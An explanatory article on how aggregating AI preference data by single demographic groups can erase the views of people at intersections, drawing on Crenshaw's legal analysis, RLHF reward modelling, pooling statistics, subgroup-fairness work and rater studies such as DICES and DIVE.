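# Intersectional erasure when AI values are aggregated by demographic group

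## What do intersectionality and group-level alignment mean?

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to design AI systems that serve people with differing values, rather than assuming everyone shares one set. In a common approach, developers sort people by nationality, religion or gender, find out what the members of each group prefer, and have the system answer each user the way their group tends to like. But everybody belongs to several groups. People who share two or more memberships, such as queer religious women, form an intersection, and a method based on one membership at a time may not represent them. Intersectional erasure is the loss of an intersection's views because data or models represent only the separate groups that overlap to form it.

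Suppose a queer woman who goes to Mass every Sunday asks an AI assistant whether to bring her girlfriend to her sister's church wedding. The assistant has a note that she is Catholic, and its developers have tuned it to give Catholics the kind of answer most Catholics in their data liked best. It advises her to come alone and talk to her priest. If it had gone by her sexuality instead, it might have asked whether she needs the church at all. Many people would be content with one of these answers. But she wants to know how to go with her girlfriend and stay on good terms with the parish, and neither group's ratings are much help with that.

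### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary comes from American employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued that courts could overlook Black women when they examined race and sex separately. She called this approach a "single-axis framework", so a single-axis group is one defined by a single attribute, such as women or Catholics.

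Her leading example was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.* (1976), a suit that five Black women brought against their former employer in a federal district court in Missouri. The Eighth Circuit's decision on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), sets out the facts, which were largely undisputed. Until May 1970 General Motors kept women off nearly all assembly-line work at its St. Louis plant, citing state laws that limited women to nine hours a day. It employed women in the cushion room, where workers made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. The only Black woman at the plant before 1970 was a janitor. The company then hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, dismissing the newest workers first as its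 union agreement required. Everyone hired after 24 May 1968 was dismissed, including every Black woman in production.

The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule carried forward the effects of the years when General Motors would not hire Black women. The district judge, Harris Wangelin, considered sex and race separately. He rejected the sex claim, partly because General Motors had employed women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so he thought the seniority list could not be prolonging any discrimination against women. Crenshaw points out that those women were white. Wangelin found some merit in the race claim but wanted the plaintiffs to join another race suit against the company. They answered that joining it would defeat their purpose, since their claim was not purely about race. Wangelin refused to let them combine the two claims. He wrote that this would create a "super-remedy"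 that Congress never intended, and that new protected classes formed by "permutation and combination" would open Pandora's box.

The employment of women in the cushion room therefore defeated the sex claim, although no Black woman had ever worked there, and the race claim could proceed only on behalf of Black workers in general. Neither claim could address what had happened to these women specifically as Black women. Crenshaw concluded that the law protected Black women only to the extent that their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

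DeGraffenreid is better evidence of a way of reasoning than of settled law. On appeal, the Eighth Circuit declined to "subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning. It upheld the result in part on other grounds, after two new Supreme Court opinions, and sent part of the case back. Crenshaw notes that other courts had by then accepted that Black women could sue as Black women.

Crenshaw's article describes the opposite error in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, where a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. The court would not let her represent all the women at the company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, and it then limited her to statistics about Black women. There were so few Black women that two more promotions would have brought their number up to the expected level. Crenshaw remarks that with such a small sample, Moore could not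 have proved her case even if she had shown that qualified Black women were available. Estimating a small group's preferences from a survey presents the same difficulty.

Crenshaw saw that her criticisms of the two courts seemed to conflict, because one had refused to treat Black women as different and the other had treated them as too different. She replied with the analogy that gave intersectionality its name, comparing discrimination to traffic at a crossroads. Cars from either street, or from both, may hit a person standing there, and it is not always possible to reconstruct which did. Black women sometimes experience discrimination as white women do, sometimes as Black men do, sometimes in both ways together, and sometimes in a way that is more than the sum of the two.

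### How a model learns what people prefer

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage in almost any voice. To turn it into an assistant, they usually train it on examples of good answers, then use human judgements of its own answers to train it further. The best-known method for this last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

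In its standard form a rater sees a question with two possible responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The resulting collection of choices is a preference dataset. Developers use it to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score *r*. They set the scores so as to predict the raters' choices as well as possible, using the formula

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

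If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to pick either. If response A scores one point higher, a rater picks it about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the assistant over many rounds to give responses that score highly.

The formula has no term for the rater. If 70% of raters pick A, A gets the higher score, and the assistant learns to give A to everybody, including the other 30%. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that such methods aim at an "average" human preference and treat the variation between people as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) similarly objects that training on aggregated preferences may build in a consensus that the people concerned do not share.

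The usual fix is conditioning, which means giving the model a group label so that it answers as that group is likely to prefer. Developers can do this with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated characteristics, or by training on one group's ratings. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions Group Preference Optimization, a technique that aligns a model to a group's preferences using very little information about the group. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, and then tuned models on the preferences of different social groups. The resulting models behaved differently,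 so the choice of group matters. Male participants rated the responses 18% less toxic than female participants did. Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them 27.9% higher on that quality than liberals did. Each comparison covers only one attribute, so these results don't show how conservative Black women, for example, rated the responses.

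### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things that people might mean by a pluralistic model, and groups enter each of them differently.

An Overton pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Asked about the wedding, such a model would describe the courses a sensible person might take. It needs no information about the user's group, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping the replies, and keeping those with a minimum level of support. A view that only a small intersection holds could fall below that level and be left out. Groups can also be used to build the answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language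 Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which models specific to particular communities each contribute a view and another model merges them into one answer.

A steerable pluralistic model responds from a perspective that someone specifies, and the test is whether its response is faithful to that perspective. The perspective may be a moral theory or a political school, but very often it is a group of people, as in the wedding example. Sorensen and colleagues' definition allows for intersections, because the specified attribute can be a set of several attributes. They also warn that broad attributes risk stereotyping people or "flattening" them, which means showing less variety within a group than the group has.

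A distributional pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. If 40% of that population would tell the woman to bring her girlfriend, the model would tell her the same in 40% of its replies. Formally, for a question *x*, an answer *y* and a reference group *g*, the model's probability P(y | x, g) should match the probability that a member of *g* gives that answer. This suits researchers who use models to simulate surveys much better than it suits a person seeking advice. It also requires the developer to choose *g*.

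Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, sorted the research by this scheme and by whose judgements each paper used as its standard. They found 29 papers that met their criteria, which gave 38 entries because some papers had more than one aim.

| Form | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
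| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Thirty-one of the 38 entries are group-level work, meaning they measure a model against a country or a subgroup. These counts describe only the papers that the search found, not the whole field. They also don't show how many papers study intersections, because "subgroup" in this scheme includes both groups defined by one attribute and groups defined by several.

### What counts as erasure

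A marginal share is the share of a population with one attribute, and a joint share is the share with several attributes together. Marginal shares do not determine joint shares. Suppose a panel has 1,000 raters, of whom 500 are women, 300 are religious and 100 are queer. If the three attributes were unrelated, about 15 raters would be queer religious women. But a panel with the same totals could include 100 such women, or none if every queer rater were a man. A developer who reports that the panel matches the census on gender, religion and sexuality separately has therefore said very little about who is in the overlap. Statisticians call the people with a given combination of attributes a cell, and cells shrink quickly as attributes are added. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that an estimate for women is no substitute for an estimate for women of a given age and religion, which may rest on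 far fewer respondents.

Intersectional erasure can happen when developers choose whom to sample, when they combine the answers, and when the model responds. The panel with no queer religious women is an example of erasure in sampling. Erasure can also happen in a panel that includes them. If 15 of the 300 religious raters are queer women and the target for the group is its average answer, those 15 barely shift it, and they usually have no effect on the modal (most common) answer. Finally, a model whose training data included these women's views may still respond to the label "Catholic" with what Catholics typically think.

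A missing mention is not enough to show that a particular answer erases someone or something. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, compared how researchers use the word "erasure" in natural language processing (the field that builds language software), media studies, law and other disciplines, and proposed a six-part definition. An analyst has to identify the target (who or what is disappearing), the object of analysis (where it is disappearing), the background conditions (unjust patterns that ought not to continue) and the base knowledge (information the output ought to reflect). The analyst also needs an alternative output that continues those patterns less, and has to show the de-emphasis, which is how the real output gives the target less weight than the alternative does.

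In the wedding case, the target is the outlook of queer Catholic women and the object is the advice. The background is a history of people telling such women that they cannot be both queer and Catholic. The base knowledge includes the girlfriend, whom the user mentioned. A better answer would take the user's faith and her relationship equally for granted, whereas the actual answer treats the relationship as an obstacle to be managed. If she had asked only what to wear, nobody could reasonably fault the assistant for leaving out her sexuality. Liu and colleagues reason similarly that a summary does not erase people's nationalities if the original documents never gave them. They limit their definition to a system's output, while granting that building the system can also cause harm. Sampling and combining are part of building the system, so evidence of erasure at those two points has to come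 from the data and the method.

Stereotyping is different from erasure, though one answer can do both. A model that portrays queer religious women as tormented by guilt includes them but gives them all the same story. The advice to come alone stereotypes Catholics and erases queer Catholics. A model can also erase people without stereotyping anyone. For example, it might correctly report what most Catholics think about such weddings and note that many disagree, but never mention that some Catholics are themselves queer and devout.

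Intersectional erasure is narrower than lower accuracy. A model with little data on a small group may make errors in any direction. If it exaggerated how far queer religious women differ from everyone else, it would be inaccurate about them but would hardly be erasing them. In intersectional erasure, the errors shift towards the answers of one of the larger groups to which the people belong. Erasure also requires the background conditions in Liu and colleagues' definition, so an assistant that misjudges left-handed accountants is merely inaccurate. Liu and colleagues offer a harder case, a question-answering system trained only on English text whose users expect it to answer questions about non-Western traditions. Whether its poor answers amount to erasure depends partly on whether the system should have drawn on that knowledge, and people may disagree about that.

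### From legal remedy to preferences

Crenshaw was writing about what courts would do for people who had lost their jobs. In DeGraffenreid, a court could examine the employer's conduct, count the losses, and order redress. She also described a basement in which disadvantaged people stand on one another's shoulders, with those who carry the most burdens at the bottom. The people upstairs open a hatch, but in practice only those near the ceiling, whom a single factor holds back, can climb through. Her remedy was to start from the needs of those at the bottom. She denied that adding Black women to an existing framework would be enough, and critics who think that cross-tabulated groups miss the point of intersectionality can cite that passage.

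Crenshaw's account concerns discrimination, which doesn't by itself tell us what people want from a chatbot. People can face the same discrimination and hold different opinions. Two Black women whom General Motors laid off on the same day may have disagreed about religion, abortion and most other things. The mechanism also differs. In Crenshaw's account, the law understands a group on terms set by its most privileged members, while in a preference dataset the most numerous raters have the most influence on how the group is represented. These may be different people. A wealthy minority within a religion could dominate its lawsuits but barely change its average rating.

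Applying intersectionality to group-level alignment therefore requires premises that Crenshaw did not need. One is the empirical premise that preferences at an intersection differ from what we would expect from the separate groups. A shared experience of discrimination makes this plausible but does not prove it. Another is the moral premise that a model harms or wrongs someone when it fails to reflect those preferences. This is easy to accept when people rely on the model for advice about their families, or when an institution treats its answers as a substitute for asking the public, but much harder when the only issue is how chatty the assistant should be. Sorensen and colleagues cite Crenshaw when suggesting that evaluators may sometimes have to consider attributes in combination, but they do not argue for this.

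## How can averaging over groups hide people who belong to several of them?

A group's average answer is the average of its parts, weighted by their size. If a subgroup makes up a share *s* of a group, then

group mean = *s* × (subgroup's mean) + (1 − *s*) × (mean of everyone else)

A subgroup that makes up a share *s* of a group shifts the group's mean by only *s* times the difference between its own mean and everyone else's, an effect called dilution. If 5% of a group differ from the rest by 60 points, they shift the mean by 3 points. A model that targets the mean will then be 3 points off for the other 95% and 57 points off for the subgroup.

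### A worked example

In the earlier example, a woman asks whether to bring her girlfriend to her sister's church wedding. Suppose the assistant has three possible replies. Reply A defers to the religious ruling and advises her to come alone. Reply B engages with both her faith and her sexuality, and helps her go with her girlfriend while staying on good terms with the parish. Reply C treats her religion as the problem. The table gives invented figures for a panel of women who each pick the reply they think best.

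| Women in the panel | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and straight | 950 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Religious and queer | 50 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Secular and queer | 950 | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| All religious women | 1,000 | 71.75% | 23% | 5.25% |
| All queer women | 1,000 | 2.4% | 21.1% | 76.5% |

The 50 women who are both religious and queer count towards both totals. Most of them choose B, but including them raises B's share only from 20% to 23% among religious women and from 18% to 21.1% among queer women.

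A larger panel would not help. With ten times as many women, it would include 500 who are religious and queer, which is plenty for estimating what they want, but B would still be at 23% among religious women overall. So dilution is a separate problem from the one in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, where there were too few Black women to show a pattern.

If the developer gave straight and queer religious women equal weight, regardless of their numbers, B would overtake A, 50% to 42.5%. But then the 950 straight women would get B, though three-quarters of them prefer A. Counting each person once is a reasonable way to choose a single reply for everybody, but it is a mistake to treat the result as a description of each member of the group.

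Averages can also hide small groups when developers evaluate a finished model. *MixDPO* (2026) reports how well a small language model fitted raters with different levels of education, using two preference datasets. The model tended to fit education groups with few raters worse than average, and the overall score hid this because those groups supplied few of the comparisons. Giving every education group equal weight only partly corrected the score. Because the raters were grouped only by education, the result doesn't show how much worse the problem is for people who belong to several small groups.

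### The modal answer

The 50 women have a small effect on the mean. If the developer instead targets the group's most common answer, they have no effect, because A wins among religious women with or without them. In this example, queer women would have to make up 44% of religious women before B overtook A. The most common answer among queer women is C. So whichever of her two labels the developer uses, the woman in the example gets a reply that only 10% of women like her would choose.

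Preference training has much the same effect. A reward model fitted to religious women's choices would score A highest, so the assistant would learn to give A to nearly all of these women.

A distributional model would do a little better, because it would give religious women B in 23% of its replies. But the average doesn't show which religious women want B, so the woman with a girlfriend would be no more likely to get it than the straight women.

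### Combining two groups' answers

The developer might try to use both labels at once by combining the answers of religious women with those of queer women. The simplest way is to average the two sets of shares:

| Reply | Religious women | Queer women | Average | Multiplied and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.75% | 2.4% | 37% | 16% |
| B | 23% | 21.1% | 22% | 46% |
| C | 5.25% | 76.5% | 41% | 38% |

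B comes last in the average, at 22%, although 80% of the religious queer women the average is supposed to describe choose B. This is because averaging the two groups is equivalent to tossing a coin to pick one of them and then picking a member at random, and only 5% of the women picked this way would be both religious and queer.

The last column comes from multiplying the two shares for each reply and rescaling the products to add up to 100%. B now comes first. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) describes the two rules, which statisticians call linear pooling and logarithmic pooling (or a "product of experts"). The usual equal-weight version of logarithmic pooling takes the square root of each product before rescaling, which still puts B first, at 40%.

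Multiplying probabilities, as logarithmic pooling does, gives low figures much more influence than averaging does. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with forecasts about which of three beds a monster is hiding under. Averaging the forecasts gives the third bed a probability of 49.98%, while logarithmic pooling gives it about 94.6%, because the low probabilities that forecasters assign to the other beds count for more. In the wedding example, hardly any queer women choose A and hardly any religious women choose C, so B is the only reply that neither group rejects.

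The right rule depends on what the figures stand for. Averaging suits a case in which two groups should each have half the say. Multiplying suits a case in which the two labels are separate pieces of evidence about one person, and here they are, since the assistant wants to know what a woman who is both religious and queer would prefer. Probability theory gives the exact condition. Suppose that among the women who choose any given reply, religion and sexuality are unrelated. Then the share of queer religious women who choose a reply is proportional to

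(share among religious women) × (share among queer women) ÷ (share among all women)

The simple product leaves out the division, so it is exact only if the three replies are equally popular overall.

Even so, multiplication works in this example partly by luck. If the panel had included none of the 50 women, the product would still have given B 40%, slightly behind C at 44%. The rule mostly produces a compromise between straight religious women and secular queer women, and the women at the intersection happen to want that compromise. If 80% of them had chosen A instead, with the rest split evenly, the product would have given A only 37%.

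Multiplication also gives each group a veto. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that if any one party gives an outcome zero probability, a logarithmic pool does too, whereas a linear pool does not. The paper treats this as a protection for parties who detest an outcome. With survey data, however, the veto can wrongly rule out a reply that some people in the population want, because nobody in a small sample chose it.

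*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a population's opinions by generating perspectives for its demographic groups and then combining them.

### What separate totals leave open

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows how many people are in the overlap. Often the developer knows only the marginal shares, which set wide limits on the size of the overlap. The share of people with both attributes can't exceed the smaller of the two marginal shares. It also can't be less than zero or less than the sum of the two shares minus 100%.

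Suppose 5% of a population is queer and 60% is religious. Anywhere from 0% to 5% of the population could be both, and the figure would be 3% if the attributes were unrelated. The minimum is above zero only if the two groups' shares add up to more than 100%, so it is always zero for two minorities. If 97% of people were religious, for example, at least 2% would have to be both.

Group totals also don't determine how a subgroup answered, even when the developer knows the subgroup's size. Suppose queer women make up 5% of religious women, and 23% of religious women choose B. That total is the same whether no queer religious women choose B and 24.2% of the straight ones do, or all the queer ones choose it along with 18.9% of the straight ones. A group's total constrains the answers of a 5% subgroup only when the total is below 5% or above 95%.

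In the worked example, only 2.4% of the 1,000 queer women choose A. That is 24 women, so at most 24 of the 50 religious queer women can have chosen it. The two totals don't prove anything else about how those 50 women answered.

### The missing interaction

Dilution would be easy to undo if belonging to two groups simply added up their effects. The developer could measure how far being religious shifts a woman's answer and how far being queer shifts it, and add both shifts to a starting point. The result is an additive prediction. The interaction effect is the gap between this prediction and the intersection's real answer. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, write it as

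interaction = cell mean − (overall mean + shift for one attribute + shift for the other)

Suppose the wedding example also includes secular straight women as a baseline, and that 10% of them choose A, 30% choose B and 60% choose C. Straight religious women differ from them by +65, −10 and −55 points on A, B and C, and secular queer women differ by −8, −12 and +20 points. Adding both sets of differences to the baseline gives a prediction that 67% of queer religious women choose A, 8% choose B and 25% choose C. In fact 80% choose B, so the interaction on B is 72 points.

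Adding or averaging the separate shifts could not produce that figure, because being religious and being queer each make a woman less likely to choose B. In this invented case, most straight religious women have no girlfriend to bring and most secular queer women have no parish to stay in, so few members of either group need an answer that deals with both.

A model can rate people who belong to two groups differently from either group even when the effects of the groups don't interact. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a model that rates women 3 points more anxious than a reference person and Muslims 4 points more depressed. If the effects add, the model places a Muslim woman 5 points from the reference (√(3² + 4²), since the two scales are at right angles), which is further than either group. Many audits count this as intersectional bias because the combination fares worse than each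 attribute alone.

Rahul and colleagues tested that criterion on 150 synthetic datasets, each with 738 subgroups and no interactions. It wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset as having interactions, while their own test, which compares each subgroup with its additive prediction, wrongly flagged 0.09. When they applied their test to 13 language models' ratings of invented Indian personas, it found interactions in 3.0% of subgroups on average, and in every model the largest involved gender identity combined with sexual orientation. These ratings reflect what models attribute to people, and interactions may be more or less common in people's own preferences.

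Averaging over groups fails even when the effects of belonging to each group simply add. Suppose 30% of secular straight women like a certain reply, being religious adds 20 points, and being queer adds another 20, so 70% of queer religious women like it. If queer religious women make up 5% of religious women and 5% of queer women, then 51% of each group like the reply, and the average of the two groups is also 51%. This is 19 points too low because most members of each group have only one of the shifts, while queer religious women have both. Adding the shifts would give the correct 70%.

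Real opinions may be closer to this case than to the wedding example. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared subgroups in 15 waves of a large American opinion survey. Each subgroup's answers were close to the sum of the shifts for its separate identities. But subgroups became more distinctive as identities accumulated, and the squared distance from the general population was 2.5 times as large for those with three identities as for those with one. If preferences about AI replies behave in the same way, simple averages will do worse for people with more identities, even if those identities don't interact. Rennard and Xypolopoulos limit their claim to multiple-choice questions in English put to Americans between 2017 and 2021.

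### Cancellation and fairness gerrymandering

Averaging dilutes small subgroups, but it can also hide large ones if their differences run in opposite directions and cancel out. The next table shows the share of people in each cell who get the kind of reply they want from an assistant, in an invented population of 1,000 with 250 people per cell.

| | Women | Men | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 20% | 80% | 50% |
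| Secular | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator would find no difference between women and men, or between religious and secular people. Yet religious women and secular men usually get a reply they don't want. Each of these two subgroups is a quarter of the population, so a bigger sample or a different weighting of the groups would not reveal the problem. The evaluator would have to compare all four combinations of gender and religiosity to find it.

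*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme version of this pattern. Its example is a hypothetical classifier, a program that sorts people into categories, such as those who will and won't get a loan. The classifier gives a positive result to every Black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. In a population split evenly by race and gender, men, women, Black people and white people each get positive results 50% of the time, but Black women and white men never do. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to produce a desired result, though they stress that it can happen by accident.

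Their standard does not carry over directly to pluralistic alignment, because a fair classifier should usually give different groups similar results, while a pluralistic assistant may rightly give them different replies. To detect gerrymandering in an assistant, an evaluator has to know what the people in each cell want and compare how often they get it, as in the table above.

Differences within a group often cancel only partly in its average. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, point out that a group average lets high scores for some members make up for low scores for others. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found a case of this in a language model for medical text. When the model predicted words describing patients, its pattern for "agitated" ran in opposite directions within minority groups,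 and an analysis by race alone would have obscured that difference.

Two attributes can also cancel each other's effects. In one of Rahul and colleagues' examples, a model attributes more anxiety to someone for being a woman and less for being Muslim. A Muslim woman then ends up near the reference person, so an audit that looks only for people far from the reference will miss a real interaction.

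In a companion paper, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns and his co-authors tested whether gerrymandering occurs in practice. They trained classifiers on four datasets about crime, law students, school performance and income. Some classifiers had to have similar false positive rates across groups defined by single attributes, and others across a very large set of subgroups defined by several attributes together. In the crime data, a false positive is a community wrongly labeled violent. On three of the four datasets, the classifiers trained for single attributes did much worse on subgroup fairness. On the law school data, they were fair across subgroups too. That dataset had only four protected attributes, but the income data had three and still showed a large gap, so having few attributes doesn't guarantee subgroup fairness.

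Their measure of unfairness brings dilution back because it multiplies the gap between a subgroup and the overall population by the subgroup's share of the population. On the crime data, the most accurate classifier scored 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap for a subgroup making up 10% of the population. A subgroup making up 1% would score only 0.01 even with a 100-point gap. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object that such a measure fails to protect minorities because it allows very unfair treatment of tiny subgroups.

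Kearns and colleagues use the weighting because nobody can reliably estimate how a system treats a subgroup with hardly any members in the data. They also argue that no imperfect classifier can be fair to every conceivable subgroup, because it is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. The subgroups therefore have to come from some limited collection. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, likewise concentrate on subgroups with enough data, because a system that appears fair to a handful of people in a sample may not be fair to such people in general.

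These arguments justify leaving a tiny subgroup out of a statistical guarantee, but they are not evidence that the system treats it well. A developer who relies on a size-weighted score should therefore not claim that it covers queer religious women if the data include only a few of them. A related standard called multicalibration, which requires a system's probability estimates to be accurate within each of many overlapping groups, also depends on enough data for each group.

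### When averaging does no harm

Averaging is harmless when a subgroup has the same preferences as the rest of its group, because the difference in the dilution formula is then zero. This may be true of many everyday requests. For example, religious and secular women probably have similar preferences about how an assistant should convert a recipe to metric units.

Averaging can be harmless when subgroups differ only in degree. If 90% of straight religious women and 60% of queer religious women prefer the same reply, the group's most common answer suits most people in both subgroups. The group average would still overstate how many of the queer women prefer that reply, which matters if someone uses the model to simulate a survey but much less if they only want advice.

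Averages are appropriate when the question is about the group as a whole. A bishop who wants to know how many women in the diocese agree with a ruling needs the total, and a correct total gives queer women influence in proportion to their numbers.

Molina and Loiseau identify when single-axis figures are enough to work out the worst treatment at any intersection. The attributes must be independent of one another, both in the population and among the people who get any given result. Even then, intersections can fare worse than the separate groups. Suppose one religious group gets loans 1.5 times as often as another, and one gender gets them 1.4 times as often as the other. Under these conditions, the best-treated combination gets loans 2.1 times as often as the worst-treated one. Finding that gap requires multiplying the two single-axis ratios, and Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost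 never meet the conditions.

Studies of language models give mixed results on whether disparities are larger between combinations of groups than between single groups. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) measured the ratio between different groups' rates of favourable predictions, where 1 means equal treatment. For one model predicting anxiety, the ratio fell from about 0.83 for single groups to below 0.72 for combinations of five attributes. Part of that fall may be noise, because rates in small groups vary more by chance. On a numeracy task, most models' ratios stayed close to 1 for most combinations. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), which examined how models justify their decisions about people, found no significant difference between intersectional and single-attribute disparities on any of its eight measures. But it had only 35 intersectional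 comparisons, against 75 to 145 for each single attribute, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

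## Do people at intersections want things their separate groups do not predict?

The interaction in the wedding example was invented, and whether real people's preferences show anything like it is an empirical question. If additive predictions are accurate, a developer can use general data on religious people and on queer people to estimate what queer religious people want, without surveying that group separately.

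The premise would hold up if researchers found interaction effects that were large compared with the separate group shifts, replicated them in new samples, and could use them to predict new people's answers. It would fail if adding the separate shifts together predicted those answers just as well. Both views would be weakened if a person's identities, alone or combined, turned out to be a poor guide to what that person wants.

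Interactions are hard to detect. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, 250 from each combination of religious or secular and queer or straight, and opinion splits about evenly. The standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 3 percentage points for the difference between religious and secular people. For the interaction it is about 6 points, because an interaction is a difference between two differences, each of which rests on half the sample. An interaction smaller than about 12 points would be indistinguishable from chance. If only 50 of the 1,000 people were both queer and religious, the standard error would be nearly 9 points, and a 15-point interaction would go undetected more than half the time.

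A further problem, Rahul and colleagues point out, is that people's attributes tend to go together in ordinary samples, so researchers can't separate the effect of a combination from the effects of its parts. If nearly all the queer people in a sample are young and secular, researchers can't tell how queer religious people differ from the additive prediction. Recruiting similar numbers of people for every combination avoids this, but few studies do it.

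### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) was an early test that used ratings from the DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). It analysed the judgements of 252 people in the United States and India on 1,340 conversations in which a tester had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation, giving about 101,000 judgements in total. If a rater objected to a conversation on any of the safety questions, it counted as unsafe for that rater.

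Groups defined by one trait, such as race, sometimes disagreed sharply. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

To look for interactions, Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models, which estimate many groups together, so the estimates for small groups also draw on data from the others. Every model allowed for differences in how strict raters were and how bad conversations were. The additive models included race or ethnicity, gender, age and education. The intersectional models also let the effects of gender, age and education differ by race. Because raters had worked in three phases, the models of the full data included the phase. For about half the conversations, the researchers had separate ratings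 of how harmful the content was, and they fitted a second set of models to those.

| Data and model | Predictive score (closer to zero is better) | Variance explained by traits and content |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings, additive | −47,374 | 28.1% |
| All ratings, intersectional | −47,349 | 29.7% |
| Harm-rated conversations, additive | −26,514 | 27.4% |
| Harm-rated conversations, intersectional | −26,510 | 26.6% |

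Adding interactions barely improved the predictions. The 25-point gain in the full data was spread over roughly 100,000 ratings, so the intersectional model gave a typical rating a probability only about 0.03% higher, in relative terms, than the additive model did. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of model had "roughly the same predictive power", but they argue that the intersectional ones give a more detailed picture.

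This comparison is somewhat unfair to interactions. The score estimates how well a model predicts one missing rating at a time, when the model has usually been fitted to the same person's ratings of hundreds of other conversations. Those ratings already show how strict she is, so her demographics can add very little. A developer who conditions on a group label usually wants to serve people whose ratings the model doesn't have, so a better test would hold out all of a rater's judgements together.

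The individual interactions give slightly more support to the premise. The clearest interaction is for East Asian women. In the full data, the separate estimates for being East Asian and for being a woman predict that an East Asian woman's odds of giving a less safe rating are about 1.1 times a White man's. With the interaction included, her odds are about half his. The interaction has an odds ratio of 0.47, where 1 would mean no interaction, and its 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model) is 0.23 to 0.93. There were only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined.

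Homan and colleagues also highlight South Asian women as more likely to report unsafe content, but the interval for the interaction runs from 0.87 to 2.83. They call it "striking" that Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less were about three times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but that interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and the study had ten Indigenous raters across all education levels.

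The model of the full data has 35 terms that combine race with gender, age or education. Only the term for East Asian women has an interval that excludes "no interaction". In the harm-rated subset, the intervals for East Asian women and for East Asian raters' age exclude it. About 1 in 20 such intervals will exclude the true value by chance, so one or two out of 35 is roughly what we would expect if there were no interactions. The agreement between the two analyses adds little evidence of an interaction, because they share many raters and conversations.

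Race interacted more strongly with the conversations themselves. The third phase contained more unsafe conversations, and South Asian, Black and Latine raters responded to it more strongly than White raters did. The odds ratio for South Asian raters was 3.3 (interval 1.7 to 6.4). But the third phase recruited only in the United States, while the earlier ones also recruited in India, so this result may partly reflect differences between two sets of South Asian raters. When Homan and colleagues used the harm ratings instead of the phase, the South Asian interaction shrank to 1.09 and its interval included 1. Only Indigenous raters were clearly more sensitive to severity. The model estimated that Indigenous women would call 20% of benign conversations unsafe and 53% of extreme ones, though this again rests on ten people. The rise among White women was 11 points.

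### Harm ratings of AI-generated images

DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) is much better designed for studying intersections. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited similar numbers of people for every combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. The final pool had 637 raters across 30 cells, or about 21 per cell. The raters judged 1,000 pairs, each a prompt and the image a model had made from it. The prompts, such as "beautiful secretary" and "Police brutality", looked innocent but tended to produce violent, sexually explicit or biased pictures. Rastogi and colleagues favoured pairs on which trained safety raters had already disagreed.

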